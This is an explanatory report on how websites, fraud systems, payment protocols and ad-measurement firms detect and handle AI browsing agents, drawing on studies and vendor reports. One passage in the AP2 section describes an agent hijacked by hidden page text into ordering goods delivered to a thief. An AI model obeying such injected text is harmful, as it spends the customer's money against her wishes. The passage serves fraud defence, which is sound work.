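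A script recorded 418 features of the browser and 50 of the visitor's behaviour. The researchers trained a classifier, FP-Agent, on 80% of the sessions and tested whether it could tell, in the rest, if the visitor was a person or which of the seven agents it was. They scored it by F1, which combines precision and detection rate, is low if either is low, and has a maximum of 1. Averaged over the eight kinds of visitor, F1 was 0.82 with browser features alone, 0.999 with behaviour alone and 1 with both.

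Typing was one of the clearest differences between the agents and the students. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted whole passages into text fields. Claude for Chrome normally changed the contents of a field without pressing any keys, though it switched to keystrokes when the team told it to type. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys, but with average gaps of 1 to 10 milliseconds. The students' gaps were much longer and varied much more, and they often pressed one key before releasing the last. Corrections were less informative, because Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as people did.

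The agents scrolled in jumps. Some moved directly to the part of the page they needed, which suggests that they were reading the page's underlying code. Others moved in short bursts, as if looking at one screenshot after another. The students generally scrolled for longer and with more variation, but ChatGPT Agent's average scroll was longer than theirs, so a rule that treated long scrolls as human would have misclassified it. Mouse movement was a simpler signal, because all seven agents' pointers jumped straight to each target, while the students' pointers left a trail of small movements between clicks.

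These differences take time to appear. When Wang and colleagues gave the classifier only the beginning of each session, its score using behaviour alone kept improving with up to about three minutes of data. With browser features added, the score levelled off after about one minute. Most agents finished a task in under three minutes, so a site that waited for the full behavioural evidence might identify an agent only after it had bought something.

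The team also tested Cloudflare's free plan with both of its AI bot controls switched on. Six of the seven agents completed their tasks. Cloudflare blocked only Manus, which is in its directory of verified bots, so the block probably depended on Manus identifying itself. This result shows that blocking known AI bots by name does little to stop browsing agents. It is weaker evidence about Cloudflare's detection in general, because the team did not test its paid bot management. FP-Agent also had the advantage of training on the same seven agents it had to recognise.

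### Four layers of signals

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a similar system called MARK. It records the timing of requests, the details of the encrypted connection, the headers (descriptive lines that accompany each request) and the visitor's behaviour on the page. They tested three open-source agent frameworks (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) and the computer-operating agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each of these made 30 visits, as did each of three conventional crawlers. Thirty people also visited.

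The site had seven pages designed to reveal differences between agents. One had a button that appeared only when the mouse pointer was over a panel, and another had a quiz whose hidden labels contradicted its visible answers. Agents and people received the same instructions to use each page once and move on. The researchers then trained a classifier on 29 visits of each kind, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until they had tested every visit.

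The table gives F1 scores from three of the studies. Each study had to distinguish a different set of visitors, so scores can be compared within a column but not across columns.

| Signal | Fayolle and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | 0.54 | – | – |
| Connection fingerprint | 0.42 | – | 0.74 |
| Request headers | – | – | 0.79 |
| Request timing | – | – | 0.85 |
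| Browser fingerprint | 0.93 | 0.82 | – |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse | – | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| All signals collected | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MARK's perfect score covers the six agents and the people but not the crawlers, which Kang and colleagues left out of the behavioural tests because crawlers don't run the script that records behaviour. The classifier identified the crawlers almost perfectly from the other layers. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had nearly identical connections and headers. The classifier never identified Google's agent correctly from either of those layers alone, but it made no mistakes about that agent when it used behaviour.

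Accuracy was much lower at the start of a visit. After three requests, all four layers together gave an F1 just over 60%. Connections and headers provided most of the information at that stage, since visitors had hardly begun to type or move the mouse. Timing alone scored about 30%, because three requests are too few to establish a rhythm. Kang and colleagues suggest putting a page with nothing sensitive on it before the sensitive pages, so the site can collect more evidence first. That would slow down every visitor, and it would help only if agents used the first page long enough to be detected.

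### How far the laboratory results carry

Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third to see how well it would handle an unfamiliar task. F1 fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for booking a flight when the classifier used only behaviour. It stayed above 0.93 when they added browser features, but the agents ran on the same few machines in every task, and the team found that the agents' fingerprints largely reflected those machines. Agents on thousands of customers' own computers would have thousands of different fingerprints, so the browser features would probably help much less.

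MARK's features are also tied to its test site. One records which pages the visitor reached, and four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 of their visits. Another site would not have that page. The 30 people used the researchers' laptop, to keep their personal network details out of the data, so some of the signals that identified visitors as human may have come from the laptop. When the team removed features that could reveal the source of a visit, the score for recognising people from their connections fell from 0.97 to 0.84, while the behavioural score remained perfect.

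Several of MARK's agents were also unusually easy to recognise as automated. Those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI always used a version of Chrome without a visible window, and their headers showed this. An agent working in a customer's normal browser window would not send such headers.

These studies included too few people to measure false positive rates precisely. If a detector makes no mistakes on *n* independent human sessions, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. FP-Agent's test set contained about 109 human sessions, so even with a perfect score, its true rate could be as high as 2.7%. For MARK, which had 30 people, the limit is about 10%. On the busier version of the million-session site, which has 790,000 human sessions a day, a rate of 2.7% would flag about 21,000 of them daily. If one session in a hundred on a site came from a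 browsing agent, the same rate would flag more than two human sessions for every agent session.

The real uncertainty is larger, because the 546 sessions came from only 56 students, whose habits probably carried over between sessions. Undergraduates also don't represent all users. Someone who uses a password manager or dictation fills in fields without pressing keys, as some agents do, and someone who navigates with a keyboard may hardly move the mouse. A detector trained on these students might often flag such people, but neither study measured this.

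Both classifiers also choose from a fixed list. Wang and colleagues say that FP-Agent was not designed to recognise an agent it has never encountered. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar problem. It had 14 language models control a browser through the same agent software, and identified each model from its clicks and timing with F1 scores of up to 96%. It then left one model at a time out of the training data and tested whether the classifier could recognise that model's visits as unfamiliar, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, but the model that was easiest to identify when included in the training data scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks.

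Classifiers can also fail when the agent software changes. When Lugoloobi and colleagues applied their classifier to the same models running in different agent software, its accuracy fell almost to chance. Training on both kinds of software brought F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Retraining also recovered most of the accuracy lost when they added random delays to the agents' actions. These results suggest that a site could keep up with changes in agents, but only by collecting new labelled examples each time. Agents change often. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools within four months, and ChatGPT Agent produced new browser fingerprints while Wang and colleagues were studying it. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions of the agents.

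Fingerprinting can also harm legitimate users. Lugoloobi and colleagues describe it mainly as a security risk, because a hostile site that knows which model a visitor's agent uses can choose an attack that works on that model.

Even a classifier that overcame all these problems would identify the agent, not its purpose. If a thief used Claude for Chrome to pay a bill from a customer's account, the correct label would be the same as if the customer had used it. Neither study included malicious visits, so neither gives a detection rate for them. Their classifiers could still provide the labels that separate baselines need, even for agents that don't declare themselves.

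### Precursor and sessions that change hands

Cloudflare's behavioural detection product, Precursor, checks visitors throughout a session, whereas a challenge puzzle tests them once and does not detect what a bot does after passing. According to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection*, the company began offering Precursor to all its customers on 13 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Precursor to catch bots by watching entire sessions* (2026) described this as general availability, but Cloudflare's own announcement put that stage later in the year.

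It works as follows:

1. When a visitor requests a page, Cloudflare's network adds a small script to the page on its way from the site. The site owner does not have to write any code.
2. The script records mouse movement, keyboard activity, which part of the page is active and whether the page is visible. It notes the rhythm of typing but not which keys the visitor pressed.
3. At regular intervals the script sends these records to Cloudflare. Several programs there check them, partly by comparing one kind of record with another. For example, keystrokes should occur only when a text field is active.
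4. Cloudflare adds the results to its record of the session and adjusts the visitor's bot score. Reloading the page doesn't erase the record.
5. If the visitor's behaviour becomes suspicious, Cloudflare can cancel the clearance that the visitor earned from an earlier challenge and issue a new one.

Cloudflare's *Precursor* describes two modes for checking visitors, which site owners can choose between. The default mode checks visitors in the background without ever showing a challenge page, but it can't guarantee a check on every session. The stricter mode shows a short challenge to any visitor without a verified session. An owner can use the default on most of a site and the stricter mode at the checkout.

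*Introducing Precursor*, by Elmore and Wolters, describes the human traits that Precursor looks for. People usually move a mouse in an arc because the wrist pivots, their hands tremble slightly, and they take a measurable time to click a checkbox after noticing it. Programs tend to move the pointer in straight lines or perfect curves. Elmore and Wolters argue that a bot can appear human for a few seconds but that keeping this up for a whole visit is harder and more expensive. The agents that Wang and colleagues studied did not try to appear human, so Precursor should detect such agents easily.

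Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* reports early findings from Precursor, which carried out 206 million evaluations across 73,438 websites in one 24-hour period. Suspicious behaviour often began partway through a session, too late for a single check at the start to catch. Sessions also often passed from a person to an agent and back. For example, a shopper might browse a store and then ask an assistant to complete the purchase.

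Sessions like these are a problem for any detector that gives each visit one label. FP-Agent and MARK both assumed that a single person or agent carried out the whole visit. A site that did the same would label the shopper's entire visit human or automated and be wrong about part of it. Scoring the session continuously avoids this, but a handover to an assistant can still look like a thief's script taking over, as it does to a detector with a baseline for each account.

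Lee and Elmore recognise this, and say that site owners need to understand the purpose of a visit to avoid blocking customers they want. They would judge visitors partly by trust built up over time. In November Cloudflare went further and offered site owners tools to see personal agents and manage their access (*See the agents, set the terms*, 2026).

Lee and Elmore do not say how many sessions changed hands, so the finding could describe a small minority or a large share. Elmore and Wolters say that Precursor makes detection more precise, but they give no detection rate or false positive rate, and neither do Lee and Elmore or Cloudflare's documentation. The count of 206 million evaluations shows how widely customers use the product but does not measure its accuracy.

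Cloudflare has since changed the machine-learning model behind its bot score and says it now retrains the model more often. According to SiliconANGLE, the company says it runs new detections in the background on live traffic and screens them for false positives before using them. This is good practice, but a site owner who doesn't know what error rate the screening allows can't estimate how many customers the detections will turn away. The screening also requires knowing which visitors were people, which is hard to establish even afterwards when an agent and its owner take turns in the same browser.

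### The objection that ordinary bots matter more

Castle, which sells fraud and bot detection, argues in *While anti-bot vendors talk about AI agents* that the industry is focusing on the wrong problem. It accepts that websites will need rules for agents, but says most abuse still comes from bots that attackers build for the purpose. Someone trying stolen passwords on 50,000 accounts is unlikely to ask a consumer browsing agent to log in to them one at a time, because a script is faster.

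Castle says AI mainly helps attackers build those scripts. It can help them study a site's defences, find errors in their code and repair it when the site changes. The bot that reaches the site may contain no AI. Castle adds that customers can count fake accounts and login attacks, but have no good way to verify a vendor's claim to understand an agent's intent.

Castle has its own product to sell and offers no figures for its claim, but the cost of running agents supports it. Fayolle and colleagues point out that agents are expensive to use on a large scale because they need advanced models and a full browser, though the researchers expect the cost difference to shrink. Castle's claim is therefore most convincing for attacks that depend on volume, such as password guessing. It is less convincing for attacks where each visit may be worth a lot, such as emptying a bank account, because the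 cost of running a model hardly matters there.

If Castle is right, distinguishing scripts from agents would be valuable even if nobody could distinguish good agents from bad ones. Xu and Li tried this in their shopping experiment, training four classifiers on 40 features of the browser and the visitor's behaviour and testing them on 600 visits. Some of the scripts posed as people or as agents. All four classifiers recognised all 24 human visits, which came from only four people. Every mistake confused a script with an agent. The best classifier made no mistakes, and the two worst mistook 46 and 47 of the 360 script visits for agents. The fourth recognised all the scripts but mistook 7 of the 216 agent visits (3.2%) for scripts.

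On the busier million-session site, an automation detector had a precision of 4.7% because it flagged 190,000 visits from benign agents. If all 10,000 malicious sessions there came from scripts, a detector that looked for scripts instead, with the fourth classifier's error rates, would catch all 10,000 and wrongly flag about 6,500 benign agents. If it also flagged 0.5% of people, as the original detector did, that would add 3,950 false alarms, and its precision would be about 49%.

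This calculation relies on a small laboratory test and assumes that attackers will keep using scripts. If they moved a tenth of their attacks to agents, the detector would miss nearly all of those attacks. Still, a site that mainly suffers from password guessing might gain more from this kind of detector than from trying to judge every agent's intentions.

Castle's objection also applies to the detectors themselves. Castle says some attackers already send the data an anti-bot system expects without running a browser. FP-Agent, MARK and Precursor all collect typing and mouse-movement data through a script that runs on the visitor's machine, so their behavioural evidence is only as reliable as the data that machine sends. The agents in the experiments sent accurate data because nobody had designed them to falsify it.

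## Account and payment fraud

Banks and online shops use many of the same signals as bot detectors, but to estimate whether a visitor is the customer who owns the account or card. Checking that the visitor is human is not enough, because a thief with a stolen password may be a person typing on an ordinary laptop. Fraud detectors compare each login and payment with what the customer usually does, and a purchase by the customer's own agent can differ from that in nearly every respect.

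### How a fraud score works

A fraud score estimates how likely it is that a login or payment is fraudulent. Transmit Security's *Blinded by the Agent* (2025) describes the signals used to compute it and argues that they are all based on the assumption that a person is at the keyboard. The company sells fraud detection, but its description of the signals is standard.

Device recognition relies on people keeping the same phone or laptop for a long time. The bank or shop recognises a returning device by its cookies and browser fingerprint, and gets its location from the network address. It may ask for a one-time code if the device is unfamiliar. If one device opens several accounts, a single thief may control them.

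Many banks use behavioural biometrics, which measures how a customer types, moves the mouse, presses a touchscreen and moves between pages. A bank compares each visitor with one customer's profile, whereas FP-Agent and MARK compared visitors with people in general. Some banks keep checking after login and end the session if the behaviour changes. Unusual hesitation can also be a sign that someone is coercing the customer.

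Speed rules count purchases or transfers in a short period, on the assumption that one person can make only so many in a minute. Account history covers the customer's usual amounts, hours, shops and payees, and the browsing that normally comes before a purchase.

The simplest way to combine these signals is to multiply the odds of fraud by a likelihood ratio for each one. Suppose one order in 1,000 at an online shop is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 999 before the detector uses any signal. A customer can order a $199 pair of shoes on her own laptop or tell a shopping agent in the cloud to do it. The table gives invented ratios that the shop's detector might have learned from years of human orders.

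| Signal | Assumption | Customer on her laptop | Agent in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Customers return on the same devices | × 0.2 | × 8 |
| Location | Customers connect from homes, offices and phones | × 0.5 | × 5 |
| Typing and mouse | Each customer's habits are stable | × 0.3 | × 6 |
| Speed | Choosing and filling in forms takes time | × 1 | × 3 |
| Account history | Customers browse before they buy | × 0.5 | × 2 |
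| Estimated chance of fraud | | 1 in 67,000 | 59% |

If the shop asks for a one-time code when the chance of fraud is above 1% and declines orders when it is above 10%, it accepts the customer's own order and declines the agent's. An agent in a browser extension on her laptop would keep the familiar device and location. Its ratios would multiply to 0.2 × 0.5 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 3.6, for a chance of fraud of about 0.4%, so the shop would accept that order too.

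### False alarms and missing signals

The 59% is wrong because the ratios can be multiplied only if the signals are independent, both among fraudulent orders and among honest ones. Here, an agent placing the order changes all five signals, so the detector counts the same fact five times. If agents placed 2% of honest orders and 4% of fraudulent ones, knowing that an agent placed the order would only double the odds of fraud, raising its probability to about 0.2%. Commercial models can learn how signals depend on each other, but they learn it from past orders, including those from before agents became common, when an unknown device in a data centre that filled in a form instantly was probably a thief's bot.

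The device, location, typing and speed in this purchase all produce false alarms, because the detector receives a value for each that resembles a thief's. Customers also share the cloud device, so a shop that relied on its fingerprint could mistake a hundred customers for one user with a hundred accounts. Transmit Security points out that early financial apps that logged in to banks for their users caused a similar problem. Banks saw one server logging in to many accounts and often treated it as an attack.

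Other signals disappear when an agent acts for the customer. An agent doesn't hesitate when its owner is under pressure, so if a scammer persuades a customer to have an agent send money, the bank loses one sign of coercion. An agent that gets product information through an API leaves no browsing history, and the detector must either treat the gap as suspicious, as in the table, or ignore it.

When a customer uses a cloud agent, the shop also loses evidence that she is genuine. On her own laptop, the device, location and typing cut the odds of fraud by a factor of 33. The shop could stop the false alarms by retraining its detector to accept the agent's device and typing, but these would look the same if a thief gave the agent a stolen password. Transmit Security warns that some organisations have begun to exempt agents from strict rules, which would give fraudsters a way to avoid those rules,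 but it doesn't name the organisations.

Speed rules can block legitimate agents, whose rapid purchases can look like those of a thief emptying a stolen card. Transmit Security imagines an agent that splits a long shopping list into 50 orders at 11 shops and finishes in 90 seconds. Each shop would see only a few orders, but the bank that issued the card would see all 50, and its rules would almost certainly stop some of them.

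### What companies have measured

Agents reach the pages that fraud detectors monitor. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that more than 65% of the customers of Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, encountered agents on login, registration, checkout or similar pages between July and September 2026. The agent disclosed no verified identity in 97.7% of the agent sessions that Arkose considered legitimate.

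*Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome's monthly count of AI requests to login pages rose more than eightfold in the first half of 2026. It gives no starting number and no matching figure for payment pages. In 2025, DataDome found that 64% of AI bot traffic hit forms, 23% reached login pages and 5% interacted with checkouts. These 2025 figures cover crawlers as well as agents, so most of that traffic may have been unrelated to purchases.

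The eightfold rise occurred within a small part of all traffic. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that AI made up 1.25% of requests to DataDome's customer sites between July 2025 and June 2026. Credential stuffing, the automated testing of stolen passwords, accounted for 6.7% of malicious bot traffic, and payment fraud for 0.6% or less. DataDome counts attempts, including those it blocked. Shares of requests are a poor guide to losses, since a single fraudulent transfer can cost more than the copying of millions of web pages.

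Data from another security company, HUMAN Security, come closer to measuring fraud itself. Its report *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that traffic from agents and agentic browsers grew by 7,851% in a year. But the share of transactions with a compromised card stayed "low and stable", according to a summary of the report, *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. Bots' attempts to take over accounts fell by more than 30%, although attacks after login more than quadrupled.

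These results suggest that the first large increase in agent traffic did not bring a matching increase in card fraud. The growth in attacks after login is more worrying, because an agent working for a customer and a thief using a hijacked session are hardest to tell apart at that stage. HUMAN's data do not show that agents carried out those attacks. The data are also weak evidence about banks, because HUMAN found that over 95% of AI-driven traffic went to retail, streaming and travel businesses.

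The volume of transactions that card issuers blocked rose by 20%, but the summary doesn't include enough information to determine whether agents were trying stolen card numbers or people were buying more online. Some of the blocked purchases may have been legitimate.

As of December 2026, no card network, payment processor or central bank appears to have published fraud losses on purchases made by agents. There also appear to be no public figures for how often banks and shops wrongly decline these purchases. A bank can hardly calculate either figure if its payment data doesn't show which purchases agents made.

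In July 2025 the vendor Transmit Security predicted that companies might have to accept up to five times more fraud. The figure is based on the assumption that existing controls stop 80% of attacks, so 100 attempts that now produce 20 successes would produce 100 without those controls. That would happen only if all fraudsters switched to agents and no remaining control caught any of them. Its paper also forecasts a rise in losses of up to 500%, which would make them six times as high.

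Transmit Security expected fraud teams' workload to double or triple within 12 to 18 months, a period that ends in January 2027. No public data show whether this has happened. The company also cites a Deloitte forecast that US financial fraud losses could grow from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. That forecast covers generative AI as a whole, including fake voices and documents as well as agents.

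### Payment schemes for agents

Card networks and technology companies are building schemes in which an agent presents evidence that it is approved, that its customer agreed to the purchase, or both. A fraud score can only infer what the user authorised and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless sign-in, writes that fraud systems and dispute processes need both pieces of information.

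Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. An approved agent cryptographically signs its requests to a shop, and the shop or its network provider checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents (VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*). The signed information includes whether the agent wants product details or intends to buy (Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*). The first version applied only to Visa's own network. By October 2026 Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double in the following months (PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026)).

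Mastercard's Agent Pay scheme replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number for a registered agent to use. In March 2026, Mastercard and Google added Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard describes as a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorised, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*.

In 2026 Google gave its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the FIDO Alliance, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing payment specifications. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared protocol for checking agents.

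EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has released a draft framework for purchases by agents. Its proposed Intent Services would let banks and shops retrieve a record, before, during and after a payment, of what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo may also develop an indicator that an agent took part. Banks could then count agents' purchases separately and measure fraud losses and false declines among them.

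PYMNTS doubts that one protocol will win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026), so a shop may still have to support several at once. Many customers are also not ready to let agents pay. In a survey that PYMNTS cites, 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

### What AP2 signs and what the shop checks

AP2 uses signed permissions called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. If the customer is present at the end, she approves the finished order directly. The harder case is an agent that buys while she is away. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and AP2's *Flow Examples* describe the steps, which for the $199 shoes would be:

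1. The customer tells the agent what she wants. The agent drafts two open mandates, which set limits without naming a final order. One lists acceptable shops and products, and the other sets limits on the payment, such as a budget.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that must run ordinary code and not a language model, shows her these limits. She confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
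3. The agent fills a basket at the shop. The shop signs a record of the items and the price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this order with its own key. Both contain a hash of the shop's record, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the record.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the company that holds her payment details. That company checks them and issues a token for the purchase.
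6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks the signatures, compares the hash with its own record, and checks that the order is within every limit. If all this succeeds, it requests payment.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The processor and the shop then issue signed receipts.

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* describes a similar purchase. The customer gives her agent permission to buy one pair of shoes from one shop within an hour, and the agent signs its own mandate 19 seconds later. An order for two pairs, or for a television, would fail the shop's check. A shop that uses AP2 through the Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard for agents' purchases, must refuse any order without a checkout mandate (UCP's *AP2 Mandates*).

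The shop can use the signature, rather than typing or location, to tell whether the customer wanted the shoes, but only if the signature is reliably linked to her. Under AP2, the customer may sign with her own key, or the company that provides the agent may sign for her after confirming her consent. In the second case, which AP2 uses in its example, the shop has only the provider's word that she agreed.

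### When a thief authorises the agent

A mandate is good evidence that an order is legitimate only if thieves find it hard to get one. Suppose one in 100 agent orders at a shop is an attempted fraud, and thieves obtain a valid mandate in one attempt in 20. Then only about one in 2,000 orders with a valid mandate would be fraudulent. If thieves could always obtain a mandate, the rate would be one in 100, and the shop could not use mandates to distinguish fraudulent orders from legitimate ones.

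A thief who has taken over a customer's account with the agent provider may be able to tell the agent what to buy, approve the limits and get the provider to sign. Every later check then succeeds because the shop, the order and the signature are all genuine. A key on the customer's phone that needs her fingerprint would be harder to misuse, but the thief could try to register a new phone in her name. AP2's examples assume that the customer's phone has already been registered safely.

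The best chance of catching the thief therefore comes earlier, when someone signs in to the agent, links a card, registers a key or approves a mandate. Human signals are still useful at these points, because customers use their own devices and have their own habits when giving instructions. The agent provider can compare a login with the customer's past logins, even though the shop sees only a cloud server. This would shift some fraud detection from banks and shops to AI companies, which would need to warn the bank when something looked wrong.

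Mandates are more useful against a hijacked agent. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, and the shop enforces the customer's limits even if hidden text on a web page has changed the agent's goal. But the agent drafts those limits, so a hijacked agent could ask for broad ones, and the customer might approve them without reading closely. AP2's two standard checkout limits cover the shop and the items but not the delivery address, so by themselves they would not stop a hijacked agent from ordering the right shoes and sending them to a thief. Developers can add other limits, and a shop could also ask the customer directly when the address is new.

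### Who bears the loss

When a thief takes over an account, existing rules are fairly clear about who bears the loss. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card, meaning use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. The shop usually bears the loss on a fraudulent online purchase, but the bank usually does if it has confirmed the customer's identity through a system such as 3-D Secure.

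A valid mandate could make it harder for a customer to use this protection, since it is evidence that she agreed. In a dispute, AP2 requires checks that the signatures, hashes and receipts match, and they would match even if a thief had approved the order from inside her account. She might then have to prove that someone else had used her key. AP2 does not specify a procedure for resolving disputes.

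Accountability is less clear when the agent was hijacked, because the customer did authorize it to shop. The protocol's overview raises the question of who is accountable for a fraudulent or incorrect transaction, and lists the user, the agent's developer, the shop and the card issuer among the candidates (AP2). Signed records can show which of them approved what, but not whether a customer who approved an agent also accepted the risk of it being hijacked.

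Ordinary mistakes may cause more disputes than fraud. In November 2026 Visa (2026) tested 22 AI models from 12 laboratories on 15 shopping tasks, in which a model had to find out what the customer needed and buy nothing if no product was suitable. The models failed 42.8% of runs. The best model passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. If a customer's mandate names one model and size of shoe, a shop that sells the agent a different one should have refused the order. But if she approved any running shoes under $200, a pair in the wrong size is within her limits, and she has to rely on the shop's returns policy or the agent provider's goodwill.

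## Advertising fraud and invalid traffic

A shop can check an agent's order against a payment, but an advertiser usually pays before anyone has bought anything. It pays each time an ad is displayed (an impression) or clicked, on the assumption that a possible customer was looking. A website owner can therefore make money by running programs that load the site's pages and click its ads. A company can also use up a rival's budget by clicking the rival's ads. Advertisers hire firms to remove these views and clicks from the count, and the firms have generally treated a view or click by a machine as worthless.

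### General and sophisticated invalid traffic

The Media Rating Council, a US industry body that audits and accredits measurement firms, defines invalid traffic in its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) as traffic that fails certain quality criteria or otherwise does not belong in measurement counts. Invalid traffic need not be fraudulent. The council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explains that fraud implies intent, which cannot always be discerned, and that visits from a harmless bot that archives web pages are still invalid for measuring ads. Some human activity is also invalid, such as the work of click farms, which pay people to click.

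General invalid traffic is the part of invalid traffic that firms can find by routine checks. One check compares the browser name with two lists described by the Interactive Advertising Bureau, or IAB (2019), one of recognised browsers and one of known robots. A request must match the first list, and the firm removes it if it also matches the second, unless an exception applies. Other checks remove traffic from browsers that cannot display images and from data centres known to be consistent sources of bots, as well as clicks that are too fast or too repetitive. Accredited firms must apply these checks to everything they measure.

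Sophisticated invalid traffic takes more analysis to find. It includes bots that pose as people, hijacked home computers, ads hidden behind other ads, and faked clicks. An analyst might compare a device's activity across several campaigns or combine several weak signs. The council strongly encourages firms to look for this class but requires them to do so only for some kinds of measurement. In its standard, the council also tells firms to establish baselines of legitimate traffic and identify outliers, so part of the work is anomaly detection. Firms may not label traffic that passes the filters "human", because the filters do not verify that a person was present.

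The accuracy of the filters is disputed. In 2025 Adalytics, an advertising technology company, reported that a tool the verification firm Integral Ad Science provides to publishers appeared to label declared bots as valid human traffic 17% of the time, and undeclared bots 77% of the time. The Media Rating Council replied that it had not audited that tool or Adalytics' methods, and that its rules require firms to remove bots after an ad appears, not before. DoubleVerify, another verification firm, said it had detected all the known bots and data centres in the report after the ads appeared. The 77% figure comes from one tool and one sample, but it is more relevant to agents because many of them don't declare themselves.

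### Whether an agent's view counts

Gilit Saporta, head of DoubleVerify's fraud laboratory, gives an example in MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic*. She asks Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to shop for a peach-scented hair product for her son. Comet may load ads as it shops, whether or not she knows it. A fraudster could have an agent visit the same pages and click the same ads with no intention of buying.

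HUMAN Security counts declared agents as general invalid traffic and undeclared or deceptive automation as sophisticated invalid traffic, according to *Seeing Beyond the Headlines* (Azad and Waters, 2026). Comet's ad views on Saporta's errand would therefore be general invalid traffic if Comet declared itself, and sophisticated invalid traffic if it did not but HUMAN detected it. If nobody detected it, the advertiser would pay for the views as if a person had made them. This last outcome is plausible, because Digiday reports tests in which Comet appeared in site logs as ordinary Chrome at the user's home IP address. The classification does not depend on whether Saporta bought anything.

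These rules give agents and publishers a reason not to disclose that an agent is automated. A publisher can earn money from an agent's view only if the agent passes as a person. Declared agents also lose access to some pages. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular sites with a program that identified itself as OpenAI's page fetcher and with an otherwise identical browser. About 21% of the sites refused the declared agent.

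Integral Ad Science also reports declared agents as general invalid traffic, so that advertisers do not pay for them, according to Digiday's *When bots look like buyers*. DoubleVerify announced a different approach in November 2025. Its new service would exclude invalid agents but include valid ones that act for a consumer the brand wants to reach, according to MediaPost. The company gave few details about which agents would qualify. ExchangeWire's *DoubleVerify Introduces DV AI Verification* (2025) reproduces the announcement, which also lists Comet sessions among the types of invalid traffic that the service measures.

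Google's *Invalid clicks* defines invalid clicks as those that "don't represent a genuine interest in your business", and gives clicks from "automated tools, bots, or other deceptive software" as an example. A click by Saporta's agent would seem both to count as valid, since she wants the product, and to match the example of an invalid click. *Invalid clicks* does not address this case. Its wording was once narrower, and required "genuine user interest".

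If Google removes a click as invalid after it led to a purchase, the purchase stays in the advertiser's report, but the Media Rating Council's standard forbids measurement firms from crediting any sale to invalid traffic.

The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (8 July 2026) lists "human-involved" exposure through agents as a grey area, under the name "agentic validity". The council expects to complete new standards in phases through early 2027, and until then the 2020 standard applies. That standard's data-centre filter exempts legitimate browsing from virtual machines. The exemption was presumably written for people using remote desktops, but it might also cover an agent such as Meta's Muse, which runs in a virtual machine for a real customer.

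IAB Tech Lab, which develops technical standards for advertising, took public comments on its bot guidance until 26 June 2026, according to TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Releases Guidance for Managing AI Crawlers and Bots* (2026). PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab opens bot management guidance for public comment* reports that the guidance covers which bots to allow, under what conditions and at what cost. These questions concern access to content, so a publisher who admits an agent under the guidance still doesn't know whether an advertiser will pay for ads shown to the agent.

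### What agents do with ads

Published figures show plenty of automated ad traffic but include little about shopping agents. According to Digiday, DoubleVerify counted 86% more general invalid traffic in the second half of 2024 than a year earlier, and the total passed two billion ad requests a month. The company attributed this mainly to crawlers and scrapers. HUMAN filters tens of millions of AI-associated bid requests (offers of ad space to advertisers) a week. Azad and Waters say that agents are not a main driver of abuse compared with established kinds of fraud.

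PPC Land's *Invalid traffic* reports that estimates of the total amount of invalid traffic differ by a factor of ten, depending on who measures what. Integral Ad Science found a global rate of about 1.2% before the 2026 World Cup, and verification firms generally report low single-digit rates on the ad space they protect.

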